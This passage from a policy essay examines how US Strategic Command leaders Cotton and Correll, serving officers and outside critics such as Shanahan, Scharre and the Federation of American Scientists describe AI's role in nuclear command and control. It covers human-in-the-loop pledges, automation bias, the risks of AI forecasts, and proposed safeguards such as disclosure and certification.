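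He said STRATCOM was losing "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor" because its staff could not use it all. He said a command that refused help from AI might as well move out of its new building and go back to rotary phones. He wanted that help for "not decision-making, but planning efforts, efficiencies". The two tasks he named were getting through intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance products and tracking the status of his own forces. He also repeated the *WarGames* comparison, saying that STRATCOM would never have a WOPR and that the aim was "just the opposite" of having a machine present forces to the President.

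Cotton then imagined the President telling him what he wanted done. At present, Cotton might have to answer that he would be back in "a couple of hours" to discuss how to do it. He would rather ask for "a couple of minutes" and return with a set of options.

Cotton was describing a request for new options in a crisis that leaves time to plan them, not a faster response to a missile attack. A missile from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes, so a commander who needed a couple of hours would deliver his options too late. In that emergency the President would choose mainly from the options already in the black book.

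| | Warning of a missile attack | Cotton's example |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | Sensors detect a launch | The President asks for something |
| Time available | Perhaps 2 to 10 minutes for the President to choose | At least a couple of hours |
| Source of the options | Mostly the prewritten black book | Planners at STRATCOM |
| What AI might speed up | Detecting and assessing the attack | Finding intelligence, checking which forces are ready, preparing options |

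Suppose that during a conventional war the President wants to stop one enemy missile unit and hit nothing else. Planners would spend hours finding the unit in recent intelligence, checking which bombers, submarines and missiles are available and how soon each could act, matching them to the target, estimating the damage, getting a legal review and writing up the choices. The two tasks that Cotton named are the first two steps.

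Speeding up only those steps would not achieve his goal. If they took 90 minutes out of 120 and software did them instantly, half an hour of human work would remain. To reply in a couple of minutes, planners would need nearly everything ready beforehand, or software would have to draft much of the plan. Cotton may not have meant the minutes literally, but if he did, AI would have to do considerably more than look things up, and people might have little time to check the result before the President saw it.

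Whether the speed would help also depends on the President. If an answer is due within six hours, getting the options in five minutes instead of two hours leaves nearly two more hours to think and consult. If there is no deadline, the President may just decide sooner.

Planning also shapes the decision, because planners write the options the President chooses from. When Cotton said that a machine would not present forces to the President, he ruled out software giving the briefing, but he did not say whether software could write it.

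### March 2025: the testimony to Congress

Cotton wrote less about AI, and chose his words more carefully, in his last annual statement to Congress, submitted to the Senate's Strategic Forces subcommittee on March 26, 2025. He wrote that STRATCOM "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (Cotton, 2025, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton, Commander, United States Strategic Command*).

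The clearest use was in cybersecurity, where AI and data analysis would help staff see what was happening on NC3 networks and respond in time. The same passage describes a pilot project, ordered by Congress, to monitor those networks for intrusions with equipment that could work alongside other analytic tools. Cotton wrote that the command needed data scientists who knew AI, and that new digital engineering methods could "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The wording suggests that most of this adoption had not yet happened in early 2025.

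Cotton wrote that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He then repeated, almost word for word, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's pledge to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

That promise goes further than what Cotton had said in Omaha, where he spoke of advanced systems informing leaders and required a human to make the decision. In the testimony, a human must also be involved when critical information is passed to them. Software could send an unchecked attack assessment to the President's conference under the Omaha rule, but the testimony might rule that out. Cotton did not remark on the difference and may not have intended it.

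AI did not come up in the open part of the hearing that day, according to STRATCOM's *SASC Fiscal Year 2026 U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Space Command Posture* (2025). When a senator asked about plans to make the military give up some radio frequencies, Cotton replied that losing early detection would take "decision space" away from leaders. His written statement says that modernizing NC3 would "expand Presidential decision space", in a sentence about better missile warning and conference links. In both places he tied the President's time to decide to sensors and communications, whereas the benefit he claimed for AI was that people would work faster.

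### What he left open

Cotton almost always said "AI" or "AI and machine learning", without distinguishing a program that spots unusual network traffic from a language model that could draft a strike plan. In the October speech, he did not name any of the decision support tools or say whether they would only organize information or also recommend a course of action. The term "decision support" could cover both a tool that lists which submarines are in range and one that ranks three ways to use them.

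Cotton also did not say who the human in the loop would be, how long that person would have to check the software's output, or whether they could see evidence that had not come through the same program. Hyten's rule that "somebody has to check" left the same questions unanswered, but Hyten, unlike Cotton, was not describing a program that could cut a task from hours to minutes.

Some of the answers may be in a document that Cotton mentioned at CSIS. He said he was probably one of the first heads of a major US military command to issue an authoritative paper on the "do's and don'ts" of AI for his organization. He said he took the matter especially seriously because his command was responsible for the nation's "crown jewels", but he did not describe any of the do's or don'ts. Secrecy is a fair reason to withhold the details of a nuclear command system, but a weaker one for not saying, for example,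 whether a language model may draft options for the President.

### The NC3 roadmap

The other place to look for specifics is Cotton's modernization plan. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Consider the Nomination of Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll* (2025) records the October 2025 hearing on Correll, Cotton's successor and former deputy. Senator Deb Fischer, who chaired the hearing, credited Cotton with an "NC3 roadmap to lay out the path ahead for NC3 technology development" and said the next commander would need to continue the work.

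In his talk at CSIS, Cotton had explained how the roadmap came about. At Global Strike Command, he had struggled to describe the network's more than 200 systems to the people who paid for them, or to persuade them to replace equipment that still worked. Like Richard, who had compared the problem to a 1973 Chevelle, Cotton used a car analogy. A vehicle from the 1960s runs but needs regular adjustment, while a modern one diagnoses many of its own faults. Crews were spending "hours and hours" on that kind of upkeep.

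When he arrived at STRATCOM he counted 110 people across the government who thought they had a vote on NC3. He called them to a summit in Omaha and told them not to come unless they could make decisions for the organizations they represented. His staff set out the existing architecture and then what it should become, in three phases that matched the Pentagon's five-year budget cycle:

- what the network needs in order to "fight tonight"
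- what it needs within the next five years
- the next generation of systems, which come after that.

The Pentagon's research and engineering office worked on the plan with the NC3 Enterprise Center. Federally funded research centers reviewed it, which Cotton described as helping to "grade our homework". He also recruited the commanders responsible for Europe, the Pacific and the Middle East as advocates, because they depend on many of the same communications.

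There is little public evidence of progress. At the March 2025 hearing, Fischer said she was eager for an update on the roadmap, but Cotton gave none before the subcommittee moved into closed session. In his written testimony, he said that STRATCOM had published three documents in the previous year formally stating what future NC3 systems must be able to do, and that it expected to publish six more in fiscal year 2025. The products to meet such requirements are chosen later.

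Correll told the senators that STRATCOM was carrying out a roadmap with the Pentagon's acquisition office. The roadmap had to address cyberattack, attacks on satellites, interference with radio signals, and new kinds of missile that are harder to detect. He proposed using a variety of radio signals and platforms, along with mobile equipment. Neither he nor Fischer mentioned AI in that exchange, and Cotton had not mentioned it when he described the roadmap at CSIS. The roadmap may well include AI, since Cotton was promoting both at the same time, but officials have not said publicly where AI would be used, when it would arrive or what it would cost.

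## The case that nuclear command cannot do without AI, 2025–2026

Cotton argued that AI would make his command faster and better informed. In March 2025, the month of his last testimony to Congress, other serving officers went further, saying the United States could not do without AI in NC3. Admiral Richard Correll, who took over from Cotton in December 2025, has since described AI as a contest with other powers that could give the winner a "possibly existential advantage".

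### The March 2025 panel

TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes three officers who discussed AI in NC3 at the Air & Space Forces Association's 2025 Warfare Symposium. The most forceful was Major General Ty Neuman, who directed plans, programs and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command. He said that if the military did not consider AI, "then we're going to lose, and I'm not interested in losing".

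Taken literally, that is a warning against ignoring AI, which few people would dispute, since a commander can consider a technology and still reject it. Neuman also made a much stronger claim, that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. His job included working out what his command needed, so the claim probably reflects its plans as well as his own opinion.

His main reason was that the military had to use machines' speed to process the large volume of data new digital networks would carry. He also doubted that a human operator could pick the safest path for an order when some links might be compromised.

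This is a good argument for automating the work but a weaker one for machine learning, because rules-based software also processes data faster than people do and is easier to check. Machine learning is better when nobody can write the rules beforehand, for example when spotting a new kind of jamming. Some of the extra data also comes from modernization, which adds sensors and digital links to the network.

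Neuman's claim is also a forecast. Seven months later, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll wrote that today's NC3 systems "remain assured, reliable, resilient, and credible across the full spectrum of conflict". If he was right, the United States was not yet losing for lack of AI. Whether it loses later depends on how much its rivals improve and how engineers design the next network. In the remarks TWZ quotes, no officer cites a test or exercise in which a network without AI failed.

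Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force's Space Systems Command was more cautious. Rose suggested using AI for maintenance and cybersecurity but said that putting it into NC3 "presents some challenges and risks" and hoped that testing, validation and oversight could reduce some of them.

The hard part of using AI in NC3 may be testing it. Asked in October whether the Defense Department could adequately simulate electronic warfare, Correll answered no. He wrote that few ranges can host advanced tests and that the tests often have to stop because of unintended interference. He was not discussing AI, but an AI tool in NC3 would have to work under the conditions he said the department struggles to reproduce, with an enemy jamming its links and feeding it false signals.

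### Two jobs for the human

Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategic deterrence and nuclear integration, told people alarmed by all this that "there will always be a human making the decision" on whether to use a nuclear weapon. He said this human would be the President and told them not to "be concerned about that".

Neuman also wanted a human in the loop, but for a different reason. He said AI was "only as good as the data that is fed into it", and that if the data were corrupt, nobody could tell from the output. He therefore thought the human should be there only to inform and to "make sure that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right".

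| | Gebara | Neuman |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the human? | The President | Apparently an operator |
| What does the human do? | Decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Checks the data |
| What would this prevent? | A launch that no President ordered | A decision or order based on corrupt data |
| What could still go wrong? | The President believes a false warning | The check is too slow or too shallow |

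Suppose an intruder changes a report of 4 incoming missiles to 40. If the President believes it and orders a large response, Gebara's promise has been kept. Neuman's promise is kept only if someone catches the extra zero first. A careful system would keep both promises, but the public can't tell from an assurance about the President whether anyone checked the report.

Neuman's version is hard to reconcile with his own case for AI. If people cannot process the data fast enough, they also cannot confirm that all of it is exactly right. Outgoing orders are easier to check, because an emergency action message is very short and crews already check its codes. Neuman may have had such messages in mind, since he had just been talking about assured communications. Incoming warnings are harder to check, because an operator can catch a corrupt satellite report only by comparing it with a source the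 corruption did not reach, such as a separate radar.

TWZ summarizes officials as wanting humans "in or at least on the loop", which would allow a weaker check. In the remarks it quotes, Neuman and Gebara speak only of humans "in" the loop.

### Correll's written answers, October 2025

Correll answered 120 written questions from the Senate committee, including eleven on NC3, but none was about AI in nuclear command. He brought up AI himself in two answers on other subjects. In one, he said STRATCOM was building an "automated and AI-ready capability" to give forces a fuller picture of the radio spectrum. "AI-ready" suggests software that could work with AI later. In the other answer, he wrote that senior leaders needed insight into the "advantages and limitations" of technologies such as AI.

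For the third STRATCOM nominee in a row, the committee did not ask about AI in its written questions on NC3. The omission was unremarkable in 2019, when Richard was the nominee, but by October 2025 Cotton had told Congress in writing that STRATCOM "will use" AI to speed up human decisions, and the nominee was Cotton's deputy.

On NC3, Correll mostly continued Cotton's positions. He promised to "explore all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to keep the network reliable, nearly the same phrase as in STRATCOM's text of Cotton's October 2024 speech. He also repeated Cotton's 2022 argument that real-time data from a wider range of sensors would make warnings more accurate. The repetition suggests that these are the command's standing positions and not just Cotton's own. But "all possible technologies" could include new antennas as well as language models, so such stock phrases reveal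 little about AI.

In other answers, Correll said he did not want the NC3 Enterprise Center to have its own power to buy systems, but that it was seeking a bigger role in prioritizing new technologies and experiments. If STRATCOM and the Air Force or Navy disagreed about whether a system was useful, the dispute could go to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. A STRATCOM commander who thinks AI is necessary can therefore argue for it and influence the experiments, but someone else has to buy it.

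Correll also wrote that the center had recently cut back its organization and shifted its staff's skills toward "key mission priorities", with a review of the results due within two years. Cotton had told Congress that the command needed data scientists who knew AI. Correll did not say whether the reorganization had brought in any.

### From "decision advantage" to "integral"

When he took command in December 2025, Correll said he wanted to "leverage data advantage, for decision advantage, for warfighting advantage". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) presents this as a continuation of Cotton's push for AI. That is a fair reading, because Cotton had used "decision advantage" to describe what AI would provide. However, more data improves a decision only if someone can trust it, understand it and act on it in time. Correll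 also said that "we may not be able to predict the next revolution in military affairs", which is a more cautious view of technology than Neuman's.

He was more definite in his written statement to Congress in March 2026, where he called AI "integral" to STRATCOM's mission, under an "AI-first" workforce initiative. A year earlier, Cotton had written that the command would use AI to help people decide faster, which made it sound like a tool rather than part of how the command does its job.

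But a workforce initiative is mainly about how staff work, and "AI-first" usually means trying AI on a task before doing it another way. That habit might be sensible for summarizing a budget document and bad for assessing a missile warning. The two phrases alone do not show which kinds of work Correll had in mind.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026), the transcript of the March 26 hearing, records nearly two hours of open questioning in which nobody raised AI in nuclear command. AI came up only in passing, once as a reason companies want to put data centers in orbit and once as an aid to designing warheads. The senators then moved to a classified session, where they may have discussed AI in nuclear command.

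Correll described some work that AI might eventually do, though he did not mention AI in connection with it. He listed cyberattack first among five growing threats and said the order was deliberate. To protect its networks, he said, the military needed to sense when a "really sophisticated actor" was changing the pattern of traffic, and then send the right experts to deal with it. A year earlier, Cotton had proposed AI for much the same job.

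He also told Senator Fischer that STRATCOM had built an "analytic model" of the threats to NC3, to help the Pentagon decide what to invest in. It is unclear whether the model uses machine learning, since the term can also refer to ordinary calculations. Smaller companies can show the command new technology for NC3 through a facility called REACH, which is associated with the University of Nebraska.

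### August 2026: rivals with AI

Correll made his fullest public case in Tampa in August 2026, at the series of intelligence systems conferences where Cotton had made his in 2024. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports him as saying that the first nation to make full and responsible use of AI in areas such as logistics, planning, sensing and command would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage".

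This is the strongest claim either commander has made for AI, but it covers the whole military, not NC3 in particular. It is also not obvious how better logistics would decide whether a country survives. An advantage in sensing could matter that much if, for instance, AI located an enemy's hidden missiles and submarines accurately enough to threaten all of them at once. A country that feared this might prepare to launch its weapons earlier, which would make a crisis more dangerous.

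Correll said he wanted to integrate AI in a way that "preserves human judgment and reduces the risks of miscalculation". Such care is hard to combine with being first, because a government that believes coming second could be fatal has a strong reason to cut testing short, even if it sincerely intends to act responsibly.

Correll also talked more about other countries' AI than Cotton had in his main speeches. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026), he warned that adversaries could use advanced AI to improve cyberattacks, spread convincing disinformation and support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks". Cotton had presented AI mainly as a way to speed up slow American staff work, and Correll added that it might also be one reason the United States has less time to decide.

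Correll's worry about shrinking decision time was similar to the one Lowther and McGiffin started from in 2019, but Correll did not propose an automated response. The remedies O'Brien preferred to automation, such as more mobile command posts, would also help against this threat.

Correll's warning about disinformation complicates the case for AI. He said the military must protect the integrity of the information behind its decisions, while rivals experiment with deepfakes and try to "delay or distort our decision-making". Neuman had relied on a human to catch bad data, but Correll described opponents who would design it to fool humans, including people in government.

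People checking the data would therefore need technical help, and each kind of help has limits. A digital signature can show that nobody altered a radar report on its way to Omaha, but not that the radar was tracking a real missile rather than a decoy. AI might spot a forgery that an analyst would miss, but it would also give the enemy one more system to deceive. In the two published accounts of the speech, Correll sets the goal without explaining how he would reach it.

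Much of the rest of what Correll said echoed Cotton. In GovCIO Media's paraphrase, he said AI would improve human decisions but would not replace people in key ones. He also said that agencies still kept intelligence data to themselves and that many programs never matured. The United States was "not where we need to be yet", he said, almost two years after Cotton told the same conference that the command had a long way to go.

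Cotton's examples were intelligence products and the status of his forces. Correll went further, saying that AI could also supply decision-support tools and wargaming systems that quickly model missions for leaders. A program that predicts how an enemy would react to each of three strikes gives planners a reason to prefer one, so its errors could influence the options that reach the President.

He also wanted new technology to move beyond demonstrations and become something "a commander refuses to deploy without". That is a good test of usefulness for most equipment, but NC3 has to work after an attack has destroyed part of it. Crews who relied on an AI tool to assess warnings or route orders would need a manual backup so that losing the tool did not stop them. They would also need regular practice with the backup, and would get less of it as they came to rely on the tool.

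Correll spoke again that month at STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in Omaha. Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, reports that he listed integrating AI and autonomous systems alongside modernizing NC3 and all three parts of the nuclear force. He said decisions made now would serve the country for "the next 50 to 70 years", and that integration, not innovation alone, would determine military success. That time scale suits submarines and missile silos much better than AI models, which developers replace every few months. A network built to last that long would need to let engineers replace or remove an AI component without disrupting the systems connected to it.

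The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, also went to the symposium to discuss its early findings on AI in NC3 with practitioners (Cortino 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*).

### Missile defense as a way in

In the second half of 2026, military leaders also promoted AI for Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that they see a key role for AI as the shield's command-and-control system is developed. Correll had told senators in March that the program was combining sensor information into a "data layer" to detect and track incoming threats, and would demonstrate its command-and-control technology that summer.

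The argument from speed is stronger for missile defense than for nuclear command. Missile defenders have only minutes to fire an interceptor, and if the warning is false they may only waste it, whereas a President who orders a nuclear strike on a false warning cannot recall the missiles.

But missile defense and nuclear command rely on some of the same warning information. In his October 2025 answers, Correll wrote that STRATCOM and US Space Command were working together on Golden Dome's requirements, including "Integrated Threat Warning Attack Assessment". If AI combined sensor data for Golden Dome, and the nuclear warning centers then received the result, that would be an example of the "indirect integration" that Cotton wanted researchers to study. To guard against it, the warning centers would need to keep receiving satellite and radar data that had not passed through the missile defense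 software.

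## Outside critics of the official position and their opponents

Critics outside the government mostly believe officials who say that a person will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But they object that this promise covers only the last step, and that AI is more likely to be used earlier, while people are working out what is happening and how they could respond. Their opponents answer that the present system is slow and prone to human error, so doing without AI is risky too.

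Many people on both sides have worked in the Pentagon, and the two camps overlap. Peter Hays and Sarah Mineiro wrote a 2024 report together on the space-based parts of NC3. Hays's study for the Federation of American Scientists contains many warnings about AI, while Mineiro later argued for AI in a public debate.

### How AI could mislead a President who keeps the decision

Jack Shanahan, the now-retired general who directed the JAIC in 2019, makes the critics' case most fully. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) treats automated launch as the easier problem because experts understand the danger well and governments can forbid it. He worries more about "false confidence" in the information that leaders rely on.

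He describes four ways this could happen. An error in one AI model could pass into others. AI in neighboring systems, such as conventional sensors and intelligence networks, could shape nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing. Language models that staff use for ordinary work could influence assessments that later reach nuclear planners. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, could behave in ways that people fail to predict or control.

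For example, suppose an image-recognition program mistakes fuel trucks near a Chinese missile base for launch preparations. An analyst elsewhere in the government asks a language model to summarize the day's reports, and the summary leaves out the program's uncertainty. A STRATCOM planner reads it and drafts options for responding to a Chinese attack. The President chooses among them without knowing that AI was involved. There was a human in the loop at every stage, but nobody rechecked whether the trucks were a sign of a launch.

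How AI presents information also matters. The Federation of American Scientists compares a green box labeled "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one labeled "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image, and under some of the proposed uses, software would choose between them. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could also overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

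These are arguments about what could happen, and Shanahan gives no case in which AI distorted a nuclear assessment. He also makes the doubtful claim that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Yet he quotes Cotton's March 2025 testimony, in which Cotton also looked forward to adding AI to nuclear systems. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop believed that AI was already in parts of the network, mainly early warning and signal processing. Shanahan's main argument still holds, because the indirect routes would exist even if NC3 itself contained no AI.

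### What Shanahan would now allow

In 2019 Shanahan hesitated to use AI anywhere in nuclear command. In 2025 he wrote that the goal is "not to halt AI adoption", and he expects AI to enter NC3 within a decade. He sees clear value and little risk in using it for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research. He also notes that experts see possible benefits in early warning and in checking compliance with arms control agreements.

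He still believes that people must make the final decision, and he rejects any role for AI in authorizing or carrying out a launch. He considers language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, and doubts that AI agents can ever work safely in nuclear command. He has thus narrowed his 2019 worry about immature technology to particular kinds of AI.

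The judgment on language models needs regular review because the models have improved a great deal since September 2025. More accurate models may be less brittle but still just as opaque. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, remarks from July 2026, attributes the same judgment to "many experts". The words it quotes are Shanahan's from ten months earlier, so they are not evidence about newer models.

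Shanahan's most concrete condition is that anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options should have to disclose it. This would take little effort, but it would work poorly when the AI was used several documents earlier in the chain of reporting. In the fuel truck example, the STRATCOM planner could not disclose a language model that the analyst had never mentioned.

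Disclosure might also come too late, since a President with a few minutes to decide could do little with the knowledge that AI had written part of the briefing. Shanahan recognizes this problem. He wants military and intelligence leaders to start detailed studies now, with help from AI companies and universities, of how AI in each neighboring system might affect a nuclear decision. If the combined risk were too great, he would accept outright bans on some uses.

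### Why a human check may fail

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that many officers would reject a false warning of an enemy launch if it came from an AI system, even though they could in principle. They would have little time to verify the report, and automation bias would be strong. Officers who relied on the software for years might also lose the skill to question it.

Hays makes a similar point with the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He sees it as a warning of what can happen when faster systems leave people too little time to think. He notes that designers made the coded locks on nuclear weapons slow so that there would be time for a last human check. Software that removes delays could also remove useful ones like this.

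Hays therefore wants displays that help leaders think, for instance by showing the trade-offs between several responses instead of asking for a yes or no. The suggestion is sensible, but it gives more influence to the person or software that writes the list of trade-offs. He rates software that sorts and ranks information in command centers as only a medium risk. That seems too low if the critics are right, because a false report that the software ranks first could lead a President to order a strike, even though no machine had authorized it.

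The Federation of American Scientists also raises a question about accountability. The Senate confirms many of the President's senior advisers, and Congress can question them afterward about their advice, but it cannot do either with an AI system. Some workshop participants thought AI might also help by correcting human biases and giving a more balanced account of the facts.

Lin (2025) suggests that phrases such as "meaningful human control" would focus attention on what the person is supposed to do. But the Federation of American Scientists found little understanding of what that phrase means in practice. Even with a better phrase, someone would still have to specify, for example, how long an operator must have to check a warning and which independent evidence they must see.

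In their 2025 primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra and Reiner expect military AI to generate and evaluate several courses of action in seconds. This could make oversight much harder, and they ask what "responsible oversight" would then require. The primer explains the technology and makes no formal recommendations, but it lists obstacles that could slow adoption, including scarce military data, cyberattacks and the difficulty of making AI work when an enemy is trying to fool it.

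### The case for using AI, and the 2025 debate

On January 24, 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies held a debate on whether the United States should increase its reliance on AI to improve decision-making in NC3. CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) is the transcript. Mineiro, who runs the company Tanagra Enterprises, spoke in favor. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, spoke against.

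Mineiro, who said she was exaggerating a little for the sake of debate, argued that AI was suitable for almost all of NC3 except automated authority to release nuclear weapons. She argued that keeping it out was no longer an option because it already helped engineers design computer chips and helped missile-warning systems process signals. These existing uses show that some uses are acceptable, but they do not support every new one. Scharre agreed about the chips and said he objected to AI in decision-making and in the information behind it.

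Her best argument was that every second software saved in identifying a missile and working out its path would give the President another second to think. Scharre called this an admirable goal but asked whether leaders would trust the result. If they did not, the software would only give them something else to argue about. Even if they did, software can speed up the analysis of radar data but cannot make a missile come into radar view any earlier.

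Scharre's main example was the Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. He said its operators were nominally in control but did not understand what the automation was doing. A nuclear crisis would be harder still, because AI performs poorly in situations unlike its training data. Newer models handle unfamiliar problems better than those of January 2025, but developers still cannot test them in a real nuclear war.

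Scharre also cited a 2007 incident as a reason to doubt that the military could introduce AI safely. He said the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours, during which a crew flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone noticing they were missing. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who was questioning the speakers, pointed out that an automatic alert might have prevented this. Scharre agreed that simple checks of that kind could help.

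He said he would be slower to accept more complex systems because nuclear command offers no real-world practice of the kind that made self-driving cars safer. Those cars had accidents as they improved, and nobody could tolerate accidents in nuclear command. When an audience member asked about AI whose reasoning people could really inspect, he said it would be a "gamechanger" but was a long way off.

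Mineiro had said that a human would always be accountable for using nuclear weapons. Heather Williams, the moderator, asked her whether investigators could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to the information behind a decision and something went wrong. "No. You would not", Mineiro replied. In saying so, Mineiro conceded much of the critics' case, because even if the President were accountable for the order, perhaps nobody would be accountable for the false belief behind it.

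Mineiro was also more cautious than her opening suggested. She wanted AI to find patterns in huge amounts of data, but did not want generative AI to help write the response to an attack. By the end she said AI became less appropriate as the process moved closer to a decision on nuclear use. STRATCOM's commanders have been less restrictive. Cotton wanted options ready for the President in minutes, and Correll has suggested wargaming software that models missions for leaders.

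Scharre accepted image recognition that tracks an enemy's mobile missile launchers, because the software has a clear task and plenty of data. He rejected software that tries to predict a surprise attack. Shanahan is much more worried about the tracking, because a country that could no longer hide its missiles might strike first. Software can therefore meet Scharre's standard of reliability and become more dangerous because it works. Scharre and Depp have since revisited their earlier views in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

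### Peters and the forecast of China's response

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agrees that humans must decide on nuclear use but argues that language models and other AI should help them judge how an enemy would react. This is the kind of work that worries the critics most. Peters was responding partly to a July 2026 meeting at the Vatican, described in Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), where Nobel laureates, AI company experts and nuclear specialists discussed the dangers.

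His example is an American attack with conventional weapons on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. Planners would give a model information about China's leaders, goals and forces, and it might produce a forecast like this:

| China's response | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear strike on the US base in Guam | 10% |
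| Nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

A commander who had expected China to stay below the nuclear threshold would learn that the model put the chance of a nuclear response at 12 percent. Peters also proposes using the model after a Chinese nuclear attack, to assess which American responses would be most likely to end the war and which might provoke an all-out exchange. The model's output would be a "single input" alongside others.

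He concludes that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But that condition is hard to test. Suppose the true chance of a nuclear strike on Guam were 5 percent, half the model's estimate. Over 20 identical crises, the expected number of strikes would be one at 5 percent and two at 10 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There have been no such crises, so nobody can check the forecast this way.

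Peters could fairly reply that human advisers have the same problem. An admiral who says that China would "probably" not use nuclear weapons is also making an estimate without a track record, and one vaguer than the model's. Analysts could test a model on past conventional clashes and compare its forecasts with those of experts. Good results would be a reason to give weight to its forecasts of conventional responses, but weaker evidence that it can forecast nuclear ones.

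Numbers can also seem more certain than they are. An article from the Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon organization, describes a hypothetical official who receives an estimate from an opaque AI system that a launch is 94 percent probable. The official could not reconstruct how the software reached that figure, whereas Petrov could doubt his warning system because he understood how it might fail. The article adds that repeatedly modeling unlikely escalation can make it seem normal. A low number could also mislead, if a 2 percent chance of losing Hawaii came to seem like an acceptable risk.

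Peters cites a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts, and he treats it as a reason not to let a computer decide. The study is also a reason for caution about his own proposal, since a model that uses nuclear weapons too readily might predict that China would do the same.

A more modest use is to look for possibilities that planners have missed. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes running a language model through hundreds of simulated crises, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The aim is "exploration" of the conditions under which a conflict settles down or gets out of control. A planner who doubted the percentages from the simulations could still notice that strikes on a certain kind of base often led to escalation, and ask human experts why.

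### The safeguards each side wants

| Who | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Shanahan | Disclosure of generative AI; studies and adversarial tests that include neighboring systems; firm limits on agents |
| Federation of American Scientists workshop | Written guidelines and metrics; AI kept away from launch authority; comparison with non-AI remedies; operator training; talks with other nuclear powers |
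| Hays | Resilience before speed; explainable systems and independent audits; separate models that check one another; a national certification body |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Human control; shared definitions; war games that test AI under stress; standards for certification |
| Scharre | Limits on the damage a failure could do; time for people to intervene; internal guidance on what human control means |
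| Mineiro | No automated release of weapons; human judgment about the response; more research on biased data and on how people use AI |
| Peters | AI forecasts as one input; humans choose the targets and courses of action |
| Arms Control Association | A formal, ideally binding, international commitment to human control; automatic barriers to AI-driven escalation; less reliance on prompt retaliation |

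Comparing AI with other remedies, such as a change in nuclear doctrine, is perhaps the easiest safeguard to adopt. The Federation of American Scientists knew of no US guidance for deciding which was better. Its workshop was unclassified, so secret guidance may exist, and three months earlier Cotton had mentioned an internal paper on the "do's and don'ts" of AI. But the government could publish the general method without revealing how any system works.

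Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* favors a shift in doctrine away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. This would leave more time to question a warning, whether or not it came from AI, but would risk losing land-based missiles before they could be launched.

Hays proposes three independent AI systems. One would operate every day, and the other two would stay isolated until an alert, when they would check its advice. If the systems disagreed, leaders would have a warning that the facts were uncertain. If all three had been trained on the same simulations, their agreement would be weaker evidence that the advice was sound.

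His certification body would set standards, oversee tests and require a new certificate whenever a model or its surroundings changed significantly. It would first have to work out what the tests should be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) reports that no existing framework credibly covers certifying military AI in general, let alone AI for nuclear command.

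### Where critics and officials already agree

Like the STRATCOM commanders, everyone in the table wants people to make the launch decision. Many also support using AI in maintenance, and some critics are open to using it in warning. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) says that advances in AI could improve how the warning system processes, verifies and presents information.

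Officials have also acknowledged some of the risks that critics describe. Cotton called for research into several of them almost a year before Shanahan's article appeared. In April 2025, Lieutenant General Gebara and the Pentagon's NC3 director joined Shanahan and staff from AI companies at a workshop on the subject. *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, as saying that NC3 operators distrusted the new tools and the data behind them. He still expected AI to "seep into" many parts of the network, including warning and planning.

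The remaining disagreement is largely about how to carry out the promise of human control. Scharre praised the pledge in the Nuclear Posture Review and said the next step was to decide what it allowed. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle into "operational safeguards". In the public statements described so far, Cotton and Correll promise human control and responsible use, but neither commits to telling the President when AI has shaped a briefing or to letting an independent body approve the software before it is used.

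## What the human-control pledge covers and whether it binds

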